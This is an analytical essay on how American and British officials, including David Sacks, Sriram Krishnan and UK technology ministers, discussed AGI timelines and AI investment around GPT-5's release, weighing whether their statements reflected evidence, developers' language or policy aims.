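### Sacks on rescues and recession

When the White House responded to a developer, the subject was public money. On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company wanted banks, private investors and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help it pay for infrastructure. She later wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a federal backstop. Sacks replied on 6 November that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI* (2025). He said America had at least five major companies building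 frontier models and others would take the place of any that failed.

Other officials anonymously gave the same answer in Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). In a letter described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren still asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whether they planned to support AI companies with taxpayers' money.

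Sacks's argument works if one company fails because of its own mistakes. Its competitors can hire its researchers and buy its chips, so the failure might barely affect AGI's arrival. The argument is weaker in a crash, when investors may withdraw from all five companies at once.

Later that month, Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Some readers thought he was preparing to support a bailout. Stocktwits' *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* reports that he was "puzzled" by this and still opposed one. The two positions are consistent, because someone can want investment to continue without wanting the government to guarantee it.

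Stocktwits says Sacks was relying on a report that AI investment made up nearly half of American GDP in the first half of 2025. The figure must refer to GDP growth, since Goldman Sachs put AI investment at less than 1% of GDP. The difference matters because investment adds to growth only when it increases. If companies spent the same amount on data centres in 2026 as in 2025, the contribution to growth would fall to zero even though spending had not fallen.

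The economy's apparent dependence on AI grew in 2026. Fortune (2026) calculated that spending on computers, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% annualised growth in the first quarter. These categories include a lot of spending unrelated to AI, so AI's own contribution was smaller. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, also points out in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* that companies import much of their equipment, though it is unclear how much, and that imports don't add to American output. The institute thinks the larger effect comes from people spending more because their shares have risen, and estimates that the two effects together add over a percentage point to growth.

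In May 2026, after his term as AI czar, Sacks wrote that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", according to Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* (2026). This confuses progress with spending. Building a new data centre adds to GDP whether or not the models it runs are better than the last ones. An efficient new method might bring AGI closer while reducing what companies need to spend.

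These posts about rescues and growth contain no view on when AGI will arrive. In August, Sacks had called AGI overhyped. That is compatible with wanting investment to continue, because AI could be worth the money without becoming AGI.

### AI investment by late 2026

No crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse had happened by early December 2026. On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. But its shares fell by more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending*, 2026). Part of the fall followed the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November (Betz, *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026), and a change of management can lower a company's value without changing what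 AI can do.

AI shares were recovering by 1 December, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,404, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later, AI shares were falling again, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England's committee described "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It also said that the capabilities of frontier AI had continued to grow since July, particularly those of AI agents and open-weight models. Falls in AI companies' share prices were therefore not a reliable sign that AI progress had slowed.

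A crash would probably slow AI progress more now than in 2025, because companies are borrowing much more. *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reported that the Bank of England put AI debt issued in 2026 at about $450 billion by the start of October. The Bank estimated that the largest technology companies alone will issue over $305 billion in AI-related bonds this year, more than double the 2025 figure (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned on 9 November that AI investment could threaten financial stability if profits arrived late (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). A developer could be right about what its models will be able to do in 2029 and still be unable to repay a loan due in 2027.

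## What British ministers said before and after

Members of both houses of the British Parliament can send written questions to government departments, which have to reply. In 2025 and early 2026, several members asked the technology department about AGI or superintelligence, so there is a dated series of answers to similar questions. No such series exists for the White House, whose advisers chose when to comment on AGI after GPT-5. The British answers contain almost no forecasts, but the press attributes a predicted date for AGI to one technology secretary, Peter Kyle.

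### Kyle's forecast of AGI by 2029

Kyle predicted that AGI would arrive before the 2029 election, according to The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), which doesn't quote him or date the remark. He had probably made it by July 2025, when Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote an article whose summary began "The Government says we may be four years from AGI". The blog post *Taking AI seriously* (2025) reproduces part of the article. Four years from July 2025 is July 2029, a month before the last possible election date, so both writers probably meant the same forecast.

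If so, Kyle had put a date on AGI before GPT-5's release, which neither David Sacks nor Sriram Krishnan is known to have done. It's unclear how confident he was, since Law wrote "may" and The Spectator did not. It's also unclear what he was predicting, since The Spectator describes AGI as AI that outstrips humans in every area, which is closer to superintelligence.

Kyle had earlier been wary of predictions. In the autumn of 2024 he said he had sat with the people building frontier models, and that none could tell him what their technology would be able to do in three months' time (Fraser, in *Peter Kyle*). PoliticsHome's *Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak* (2025) reported that in January 2025 he found it very hard to predict which sectors AI would disrupt beyond the next year or 18 months. Both remarks are consistent with a forecast of AGI by 2029, because someone can expect AI to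 become that capable without knowing whose job it will change first. But they suggest that he had reason to treat that date as uncertain.

The forecast does not appear in Kyle's main official speeches that summer. On 16 June, in *Peter Kyle’s speech at Giant Ideas* (Kyle, 2025), he spoke of a small window to decide how the AI revolution would differ from earlier ones. Two weeks later, in *Peter Kyle’s speech at CityWeek 2025*, he said AI differed from past waves of technology in its "sheer speed". He did not mention AGI in either speech.

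Kyle did not mention AGI on 3 September either, four weeks after GPT-5's launch and two days before he left the post. In *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025* he noted that the computing power needed to train leading AI systems had doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and he did not suggest that progress had slowed. The speech is no evidence that GPT-5 changed his mind about his forecast, because he had also been silent about AGI in June and July, before the launch.

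### Kendall's speeches

In her first speech on AI as technology secretary, on 28 January 2026, Liz Kendall described AI as "still only at the foothills of its potential" and later promised "an Industrial Revolution in a decade" (Kendall, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). She did not mention AGI, and both phrases are about AI in general, so neither shows whether she thought AGI was near or far off. On 3 March she told a House of Lords committee that AI was "possibly still in the foothills of its development" (Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026).

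The change of minister is a simpler explanation for Kendall's silence on Kyle's 2029 forecast than the government dropping that date after GPT-5, though either is possible. The two ministers' scripted speeches are much alike, with long passages on growth, skills and data centres and no date for AGI. Kyle seems to have given his forecast elsewhere, and Kendall is not known to have made one or commented on his.

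Kendall also had less need for a forecast, because existing AI gave her enough reason for her policies on adoption and jobs. She argued that Britain should aim to adopt AI faster than other countries rather than compete with America or China to build the biggest data centres. Her main announcement on jobs was a Future of Work Unit to study AI's effect on employment and coordinate the government's response.

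### The written answers, line by line

The department was already using standard wording before GPT-5. On 14 July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, answered a question about how many jobs AI might destroy. She gave no number and wrote that the government was "planning for a range of plausible outcomes" (parliamentary record, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three days later Lord Vallance, the science minister, used the same sentence in reply to a similar question from the Lords. His opening differed from hers only in listing productivity gains among AI's benefits.

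Neither answer mentions AGI. The department's clearest reference to it before August 2025 came in the Lords on 5 June, when a minister explained how the government would regulate AI. One issue he raised was what would happen as AGI, superintelligence and the newest models "come along", according to Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. He seemed to expect all of them to arrive, but he was speaking off the cuff and gave no date.

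The table shows the written answers ministers gave after GPT-5's release. The last column covers the AI Security Institute, the department's unit for testing frontier models.

| Date | Minister | Asked about | On AGI and superintelligence | What the institute's evidence is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Kanishka Narayan | Transformative AI | No mention | Informing the government's understanding and strategy |
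| 3 December 2025 | Kanishka Narayan | Superintelligence | The possibility of both "must be taken seriously" | Understanding the risks |
| 17 December 2025 | Baroness Lloyd | Superintelligence | Same words | Understanding the risks |
| 21 January 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | AGI | The possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously" | Preparing for the risks |

Narayan's October and January answers differ mostly because he was asked different questions, so they are not strong evidence that he had begun to take AGI seriously that winter. In October an MP asked whether transformative AI mattered to competition between countries, and Narayan's reply covered investment and British companies. The December question, which he answered in January, was about superintelligence, and his reply covered superintelligence and AGI together.

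Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister in the Lords, gave an almost identical answer two weeks after his. Both wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" and used the slightly odd phrase "for which the UK need to be prepared", so they were evidently working from the same text. A Conservative government had already promised in 2021 to take the possibility of AGI seriously.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that Narayan changed his wording in two ways in January. He wrote that the institute's evidence would equip the government to "prepare for" the risks, where in December he had written "understand". He added that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress, which could transform society and national security. The first change is very weak evidence that the department had become more worried, because Lord Leong, a government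 whip who answers for the department in the Lords, went back to "understand" when he described the institute's role on 3 February. The second is slightly better evidence, because Baroness Lloyd also spoke of preparing for rapid advances in a Lords debate that January, but neither minister said how likely such advances were.

### Forecasting and preparing

A commitment to prepare for AGI is a promise the government can keep or break whether or not AGI arrives, unlike a forecast, which events can prove wrong.

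Like Jake Sullivan's planning assumption, such a promise reveals little about a timeline, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs *C*, and saves *B* if AGI arrives within ten years but nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that it does arrive, preparing is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* / *B*

To use illustrative figures, a minister should spend £1 billion on preparations that would save £50 billion if AGI arrived, provided the chance of AGI is above 2%. Ministers who put the chance at 5% and at 60% would therefore make the same promise to prepare, and one whose estimate fell from 60% to 5% after GPT-5 would have no reason to withdraw it.

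The government's promises on AI legislation changed during 2025. In June the minister in the Lords said the government remained committed to legislation and hoped to open a public consultation before the end of the year. By September the government faced mounting criticism for failing to deliver the binding rules it had pledged, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. In December Narayan promised only "further steps, where required".

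In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not even published the consultation. Baroness Lloyd replied that the government did not speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament). GPT-5 came out between the June promise and the December one, but ministers also changed in that period, and the bill was already late. Nobody in the department is known to have said that the law could wait because AGI now looked further off.

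### What the Lords heard about 2030

On 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked the government when it expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied that there was considerable debate, and that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament (2026)). No minister came closer to giving a date in these exchanges, but Lord Leong did not say how many experts held this view or whether the department shared it.

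Berger thanked him for saying that people expected superintelligent AI within "the next couple of years". She had turned a possibility into an expectation, left out the unnamed experts, and brought the date forward from 2030, which was almost four years away. Later in the debate Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that most experts predicted AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Lord Leong corrected neither of them, so anyone quoting the debate selectively could claim that the government had accepted either 2028 or 2045 as the date.

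Lord Leong had been just as non-committal on 22 January. When one peer mentioned the *AI 2027* scenario and asked how the government was preparing, he described the institute's research and its work with other countries, but didn't comment on the scenario's dates. When another asked for a timetable for laws on AGI and superintelligence, he explained how existing regulators oversee AI (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Baroness Lloyd was more sceptical in her own debate that month, saying that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether it was achievable.

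Berger now leads a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and more than 125 British lawmakers had backed the campaign by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Ministers could agree to that recognition, too, without saying when they expect superintelligence to arrive.

### The AI Security Institute's evidence

The institute gives British ministers their own staff to test the leading models, which few politicians have, so ministers could in principle have judged GPT-5 without relying on OpenAI's publicity or the reaction to it.

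Ministers made limited use of this evidence in public. Lord Leong told the Lords in February that the institute had carried out more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months, against "red lines" that included deception and a model's ability to copy itself, but he did not report any results. The number of tests doesn't indicate how close AGI is. The tests he described also measure dangers rather than general ability, and a model that can copy itself to another computer might still be unable to do an accountant's job.

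Baroness Lloyd said the institute had found a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the past 18 months, and that continued growth was almost certain. This was a loose forecast, since it gave no rate of growth. The reported rise counts against the idea that AI had stopped improving. But the 18 months began in mid-2024, a year before GPT-5, so progress could have slowed near the end even if the rise over the whole period was large.

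In March Emran Mian, the department's most senior civil servant, told the Lords committee about the institute's latest trends report, which highlighted AI's rapid improvement at cyber tasks. Such skills can help people defend or attack computer systems. The finding is useful for deciding what to protect, but cyber skill is only one part of what AGI would need.

In the February debate, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told Lord Leong that the second International AI Safety Report, published that day with guidance from 100 experts, had found capabilities improving faster than expected. This evidence bears more directly on timelines, because anyone who had expected slower progress should have considered an earlier date for AGI. Lord Leong replied by citing the number of tests and did not say whether the department's expectations had changed.

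Ministers also sometimes overstated what the institute could do. Lord Leong had said in January that it was doing all the necessary tests to ensure safety before any products were released. Mian said the institute depends on developers' cooperation, both before and after release. When asked how it could intervene if it found something really dangerous, he said companies had responded well to its advice but did not mention any power to block a model.

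### Steadiness, or no forecast at all?

The department's repeated wording arguably reflects a steady view. In January 2025 the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* described AI capabilities as "developing at an extraordinary pace", and Narayan used the same words in October, after GPT-5 had disappointed many people. In December, while the Bank of England was warning about AI share prices, he and Baroness Lloyd still wanted the possibility of AGI taken seriously. The department tests models all year, so it has less reason than most to change its mind over one launch. Its answers contain nothing like Krishnan's claim that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

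The objection is that these words would fit almost any timeline. An official who expected AGI in 2029 or in 2050 could have written them, so they barely help tell those beliefs apart, and reading the same sentence again adds nothing. In the known answers, Narayan's standard wording on AGI first appears in December 2025, so it can't establish that the department held the same view before and after August.

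The second case is stronger. At most, the wording shows that the department had not dismissed the possibility of AGI. Ministers repeated other people's forecasts about AI but did not publish one of their own for AGI. In March, Kendall told the committee that the Office for Budget Responsibility expected AI to raise productivity by 0.2% and that the IMF thought it could be up to 1.5%.

Law proposed judging the government by its actions. If it really believed AGI was coming before 2030, he argued, it would treat AGI as a national emergency, make energy cheaper and increase computing power a hundredfold. Kyle was planning a 20-fold increase in Britain's capacity by the end of the decade. The computing power needed to train a leading model would grow 256-fold in four years at the doubling rate Kyle cited at Mansion House, so Britain would fall further behind.

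This suggests that Britain was not seriously competing to build AGI itself, but it is weaker evidence about what ministers expected. The Spectator's sources blamed the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, for refusing to give data centres priority for grid connections. A technology secretary who was convinced that AGI would arrive by 2029 could still have lost the argument over grid connections in cabinet.

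## Evidence, developers' language or policy aims

British ministers' written answers about AGI barely changed. In Washington, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan said something new about AGI in the weeks after GPT-5's launch, though nobody can show that their timelines had changed. They may have been responding to evidence of what AI could do, repeating what developers were saying, or defending policies they already favoured.

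### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Evidence | Developers' language | Policy aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after new measurements of AI's abilities | Soon after companies' statements | When the policy needs defending |
| Direction | Earlier or later, depending on the results | The same as the companies' | Whichever helps the policy |
| Size | In proportion to the results | About as large as the companies' change | As large as the argument requires |
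| Wording | Refers to tests and trends | Borrows companies' phrases | Refers to the policy's goals |

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is a good example of a forecast revised because of evidence. At the start of 2025, its author gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, the author lowered these to about 15% and 45%. The author had thought the best models might already have a time horizon of eight hours, but METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes.

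The passage of time explains a little of the drop. If the 25% was spread evenly over four years, the chance for the time remaining in August would have been about 22%. Moving from there to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, a much smaller update than the 1/33 needed to move an adviser from 40% to 2%, which is one reading of Krishnan's "effectively proven wrong". The author also saw evidence for earlier automation. Progress had matched or slightly beaten the long-run trend, which made the trend more likely to last, partly offsetting the evidence against automation by 2033.

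Policy aims are the likeliest explanation when someone would draw the same conclusion from opposite events. Let *H* be the claim that AI needs little regulation, and *E* the release of an impressive new model. An adviser's confidence in *H* before the release should equal the average of what it would be afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*H* | not *E*)

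Suppose an adviser is 60% confident that AI needs little regulation and thinks the next model is as likely to impress as to disappoint. If an impressive model would raise that confidence to 70%, a disappointing one has to lower it to 50%. An adviser who would go up to 70% either way isn't learning anything from the model.

### What developers said about AGI in 2025

On 5 January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" and was starting to aim beyond it, for superintelligence. In a Bloomberg interview published the same day, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). Time reported that he also told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. By 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, he was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI (Nolan 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

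By the summer he sounded less interested in the term AGI. At a conference in early June he said that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", as AI Magazine (2025) reported. He thought the "shockingly smooth exponential" of progress was far more important than whether people declared AGI in 2026 or 2028. In August, probably on the 7th or 8th, CNBC asked him whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, and he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025, reprinting CNBC's report of 11 August).

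On 25 August Goldman described a wholesale shift in how Silicon Valley talked. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years. By late August he was arguing in the *New York Times* that the industry should stop fixating on superhuman AI.

Some developers still had high expectations. Dario Amodei had never liked the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive by 2027. Executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled". Goldman noted, however, that some people use the phrase to mean that AGI is imminent, while others mean only that models will keep improving.

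| Date in 2025 | Developers and investors | Officials and former officials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Altman is confident OpenAI knows how to build AGI, but finds the term sloppy | |
| Late January | Amodei keeps his forecast of 2026 or 2027 | Sacks discusses America's lead over China, not AGI |
| 4 March | | Buchanan expects extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years |
| April | Schmidt expects AGI in three to five years | |
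| Early June | Altman says the definition of AGI mostly doesn't matter | |
| 7 or 8 August | Altman says AGI is not a very useful term | |
| 9 August | | Sacks calls AGI overhyped |
| By 25 August | Schmidt tells the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI | |
| By 9 September | | Krishnan says imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" |
| December | | Narayan says the possibility of AGI must be taken seriously |

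Altman's retreat was smaller than it looked. He had disliked the term "AGI" even at his most confident, and in November 2024 he said that asking whether a system was AGI had become "too coarse as we get closer". When he complained about the term to CNBC, he gave no later date for the technology and spoke of a "continuing exponential" in what models could do. Milmo and Kerr (2025) noted in *‘It’s missing something’* on 9 August that OpenAI was still using the term to promote GPT-5.

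Companies also have reasons to change how they talk about AGI that are unrelated to how close it is. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI is central to their pitch to investors, which gives them a reason to emphasize it. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman he thought Altman was playing down AGI to avoid regulation while still building more powerful models.

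OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it another reason to be careful with the word "AGI". Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's future technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause. Officials who treated OpenAI's use of the word as a guide to timelines could therefore have been responding to language shaped by a contract negotiation.

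### Did Sacks and Krishnan follow the developers?

Altman's CNBC interview came a day or two before Sacks's post, so the timing fits the idea that Sacks was following developers, but the content fits it less well. Altman thought AGI was a poor term for something still approaching, while Sacks thought the predictions themselves were overblown. Sacks could have felt freer to say so after Altman's remark, but he did not get the argument from Altman.

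Sacks's post, which Marginal Revolution reproduces in full, twice cites Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Srinivasan had argued that many models with similar abilities would produce a balance of power instead of "a single dominant AGI". Sacks also took from him the idea that AI works "middle-to-middle", with people needed at the start and end of a task. This suggests that Sacks was listening more to venture capitalists than to the heads of AI companies.

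Sacks cannot have been responding to Goldman's article, which appeared 16 days after his statement and listed him among the people who had cooled on AGI. Krishnan might have been, since the exact date of his statement is unknown. He called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction". Nick Patience, an industry analyst, had already told CNBC that AGI was "a bit of a distraction", promoted by those who needed to raise astonishing amounts of money. But "distraction" is a common word, and neither Altman nor Patience had said that anything was proven wrong.

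Officials may also have influenced how companies described AI. Developers wanted favourable treatment from the Trump administration, whose advisers disliked talk of all-powerful AI, so a company might reasonably have described its work differently. There is no direct evidence that this is why Altman came to dislike the term "AGI", and he had complained about it before Trump took office.

### Sacks on strong and weak models

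Sacks found support for light regulation in very different events. In January he thought DeepSeek's strength showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. In August he thought the latest American models showed that the people warning of catastrophe, who mostly wanted more regulation, had been wrong. He seems to resemble the adviser in the example, who becomes more confident whatever happens.

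But a strong R1 and a modest GPT-5 both suggest that no company is far ahead of the others. Someone who wants less regulation can use both facts without contradiction. If China is close behind, slowing American companies could let Chinese companies overtake them, and if no developer is about to pull far ahead, slowing them has less benefit. Sacks's August argument also depended on how GPT-5 performed. If it had been far better than every other model, he could not have written that the leading models were clustering.

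A result that would have changed his policy is harder to find. If GPT-5 had been far ahead, he could have argued that America should press its advantage. He is not known to have named any finding that would persuade him to support stricter rules. In his post, he also objected to regulation for a reason that did not depend on what models could do. He thought the most likely dystopia was a "marriage of corporate and state power", in which governments used AI companies' safety teams to censor people. More capable AI would strengthen that fear.

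Sacks's policy has been steady since. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). We can't infer much from his policy about how he read each event. He opposed regulation throughout that period, but that doesn't prove he ignored the evidence, since people can have principled reasons for a policy that no new model would affect.

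Evidence explains part of what Sacks wrote. He wrote within two days of a major release and referred to tests, and METR's results supported his claim about takeoff. But the similarity of competing models doesn't show that AGI was overhyped, and policy aims better explain why he added that claim.

### Krishnan's race for market share

Krishnan defined the AI race with China without reference to AGI. He argued that America wins if most of the world uses its "stack", meaning its chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested measuring this by how much text each country's models process, though Axios noted that this would be very hard to count for Chinese systems.

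This definition makes more sense if AGI is far away. Over twenty years, countries that build their industries around American chips may keep buying them, and Chinese chipmakers that lose those sales will have less to spend on research. If AGI arrives in 2027, sales matter less than which country has the most computing power when it does. Amodei's argument at the same conference fits the shorter timeline. He said that selling chips to China was self-defeating because China would use them to improve its models. Krishnan's reply, that the sales slowed Chinese companies such as Huawei by taking revenue from them, fits the longer one.

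The claim that imminent AGI had been disproved therefore helped Krishnan by removing one of the best objections to his policy. His wording was also far stronger than GPT-5 could support, as one would expect if policy aims had shaped it. The *Financial Times* reported that analysts thought Washington had turned to spreading American chips and models because it no longer considered AGI a risk. Mowshowitz objected in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that this got the order wrong. The administration had been pursuing market share for months, and had struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, before GPT-5 was released.

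The dates support him. Nvidia's H20 is a chip slowed down to comply with American export rules. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, but in July, after a visit from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump signalled that he was likely to approve sales. GPT-5 came out in August. Most of the AI Action Plan was written even earlier. Dean Ball, the White House adviser who drafted it, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that by late April the draft was about 75% the same as the published version.

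GPT-5 cannot have caused policies that came before it, but an earlier belief about AGI might have. Perhaps Krishnan had long thought AGI was distant, favoured chip sales for that reason, and saw GPT-5 as confirmation. His timeline would then have shaped his policy, not the reverse. We can't rule this out, because he made no known forecast before August. It still would not justify "effectively proven wrong", because already holding a belief does not make new evidence for it any stronger.

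Ball, who shared much of the administration's programme, left the White House at about the time GPT-5 launched. Mowshowitz quoted his view that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". Ball thought frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He was discussing progress, not the date of AGI, and by the autumn he no longer had to speak for the government. But he shows that someone could support the Action Plan, and see a legitimate case for selling more chips to China, without concluding that AI had stalled.

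### Buchanan's trend lines

Ben Buchanan told Ezra Klein in March 2025 that his expectations came from trend lines, not from corporate hype. His record gives this some support. He was arguing for the importance of computing power in 2020, before Anthropic existed and well before ChatGPT was released. He also doubted that AI would meet the full definition of AGI within about four years, although Altman had just predicted AGI during Trump's term, which suggests that Buchanan wasn't only repeating developers' claims.

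Still, trend lines are hard to separate from company statements, because developers run many of the tests themselves and choose which results to publish. Scaling laws, the trend Buchanan knew best, describe how accurately a model predicts text. Using them to estimate when a model will be able to do an office worker's job requires a further judgment. Buchanan expected very capable systems by about 2027, as did Amodei. They may have reached similar dates because they were looking at the same data, or because people in government and the companies were talking to each other.

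Later events did not show which explanation was right either. When some developers became less enthusiastic about AGI in August 2025, Buchanan did not follow them, and late that year he said that progress was, if anything, accelerating. This counts against the idea that he was echoing OpenAI. But he was advising Anthropic, which had not changed its language, so he would have said much the same whether he was following the evidence or Anthropic.

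If we suspect Sacks because every event fitted his policy of deregulation, we should apply the same standard to Buchanan. Buchanan was an architect of the chip controls, and his view that DeepSeek's success was no surprise suited that policy. But he gave rough dates, so other people could at least check whether he moved them later.

### Peter Kyle and other European leaders

Peter Kyle reportedly forecast AGI before the 2029 election. Developers were making similar forecasts early in 2025, when Altman expected AGI by January 2029, but Kyle also had access to the AI Security Institute's tests. Without his exact words, we can't tell which he relied on. The developers' influence is clearer in the case of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She said in May 2025 that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026, and the Commission reportedly based this forecast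 on statements by company leaders.

British ministers did not copy the retreat from the word AGI after August, and their department's standard answer still used it that December. What they wrote is consistent with the institute's reports of rising capabilities, but also with a wish to avoid a new commitment while the AI bill was late. Because the answers barely changed, the tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

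### How industry views reach officials

Careers are the most visible channel. Krishnan worked at Microsoft, Facebook, Snapchat, Yahoo and Twitter before joining Andreessen Horowitz in 2021. He left in November 2024, a month before Trump announced his appointment. The Revolving Door Project reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. These donations don't show that anyone told Krishnan what to think about AGI.

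A venture capitalist's financial interests don't clearly favour one view of AGI. Investors in frontier developers gain if others think AGI is near and worth paying for. Investors in smaller companies that build products on frontier models gain if no developer captures all the value. Sacks had interests on both sides, since his firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in xAI. His post called the spread of specialised applications "great news for the startup ecosystem", which fits the second interest. But if he had predicted AGI by 2028, critics could just as easily have attributed that to his firm's investment in xAI.

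The Democrats' ties are mostly with Anthropic. The company has taken advice from Buchanan and, according to The Daily Beast, hired Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had both worked in Biden's White House. There were also links while Biden was in office. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, a senior Biden adviser, recruited Buchanan from Georgetown under a law that lets federal agencies borrow outside staff. Both men had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the newspaper reported that some people saw a conflict of interest. But funders may support people who already agree with them, so these ties don't show that money shaped Buchanan's expectations.

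Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring annoyed the Trump officials who worked on AI. This may have affected how they received the company's forecasts. If short timelines came mainly from a company that had hired many of their predecessors, officials had a political reason to doubt those timelines, whatever the evidence.

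Briefings are another channel, and Ball's account suggests why they could matter. He said many people in government had few ready-made ways of thinking about AI, so influence went to whoever seemed to have something useful to say when a question came up. Senior staff needed answers at once, and the chief of staff could barely look beyond the next ten days. The White House asked for public comments on the Action Plan and received more than 10,000, many of which Ball found very helpful. But he had done most of his research before he took the job, and he thought people had to arrive with their ideas "fully baked".

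Officials who have no time to develop ideas in office also have little time to revise their AGI timelines. They will tend to interpret each new model to fit the view they brought with them. Even sincere officials would then take every event as support for the same conclusion, which would look as if policy aims were driving their views.

Independent testing could correct for this, but officials have to use it. The American delegation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris included Krishnan but nobody from the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body. Some people in Washington also had little direct experience of the models. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, said in August that many people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. He added that some employers restricted which models their staff could use. People in that position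 have to rely on a model's reputation, and GPT-5's reputation was worse than its test results.

People in the White House may have learned of that reputation through the press. Ball said that everyone there still read the *New York Times*. Around the time of Krishnan's post, Schmidt and Gary Marcus criticised the fixation on superhuman AI in separate articles in the newspaper. There is no evidence that Krishnan was responding to either article.

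### Convenient conclusions can be correct

Sacks himself has argued that people's interests explain their views. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, according to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in funding for work on existential risk, much of it to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, a movement many of the donors belong to, replied that rich people worrying about a risk doesn't make it less serious.

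Adelstein's reply also applies to Sacks. Being an investor who opposed regulation does not make him wrong about takeoff, but it does affect how much we learn from his dismissal of a fast one. Suppose there were a 90% chance he would dismiss a fast takeoff if none was coming, and an 80% chance if one was. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.125, so his word alone should barely change anyone's forecast. The same would apply to an Anthropic executive who says that powerful AI is close. In both cases it's better to look at the evidence they cite.

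### What the tests cannot separate

Three American speakers and a handful of British ministers are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since most of them made only one clear statement about AGI. We would need several statements from the same speaker to test which way their expectations moved. If Sacks had commented on AGI after each major release of 2025, we could check whether good results ever led him to expect it sooner.

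Officials' public statements also understate disagreement within a government. Ball said that officials vetting candidates for the Trump administration asked them to predict the president's position on an issue and make a convincing case for it. People chosen partly for that skill will tend to defend the president's policies in public.

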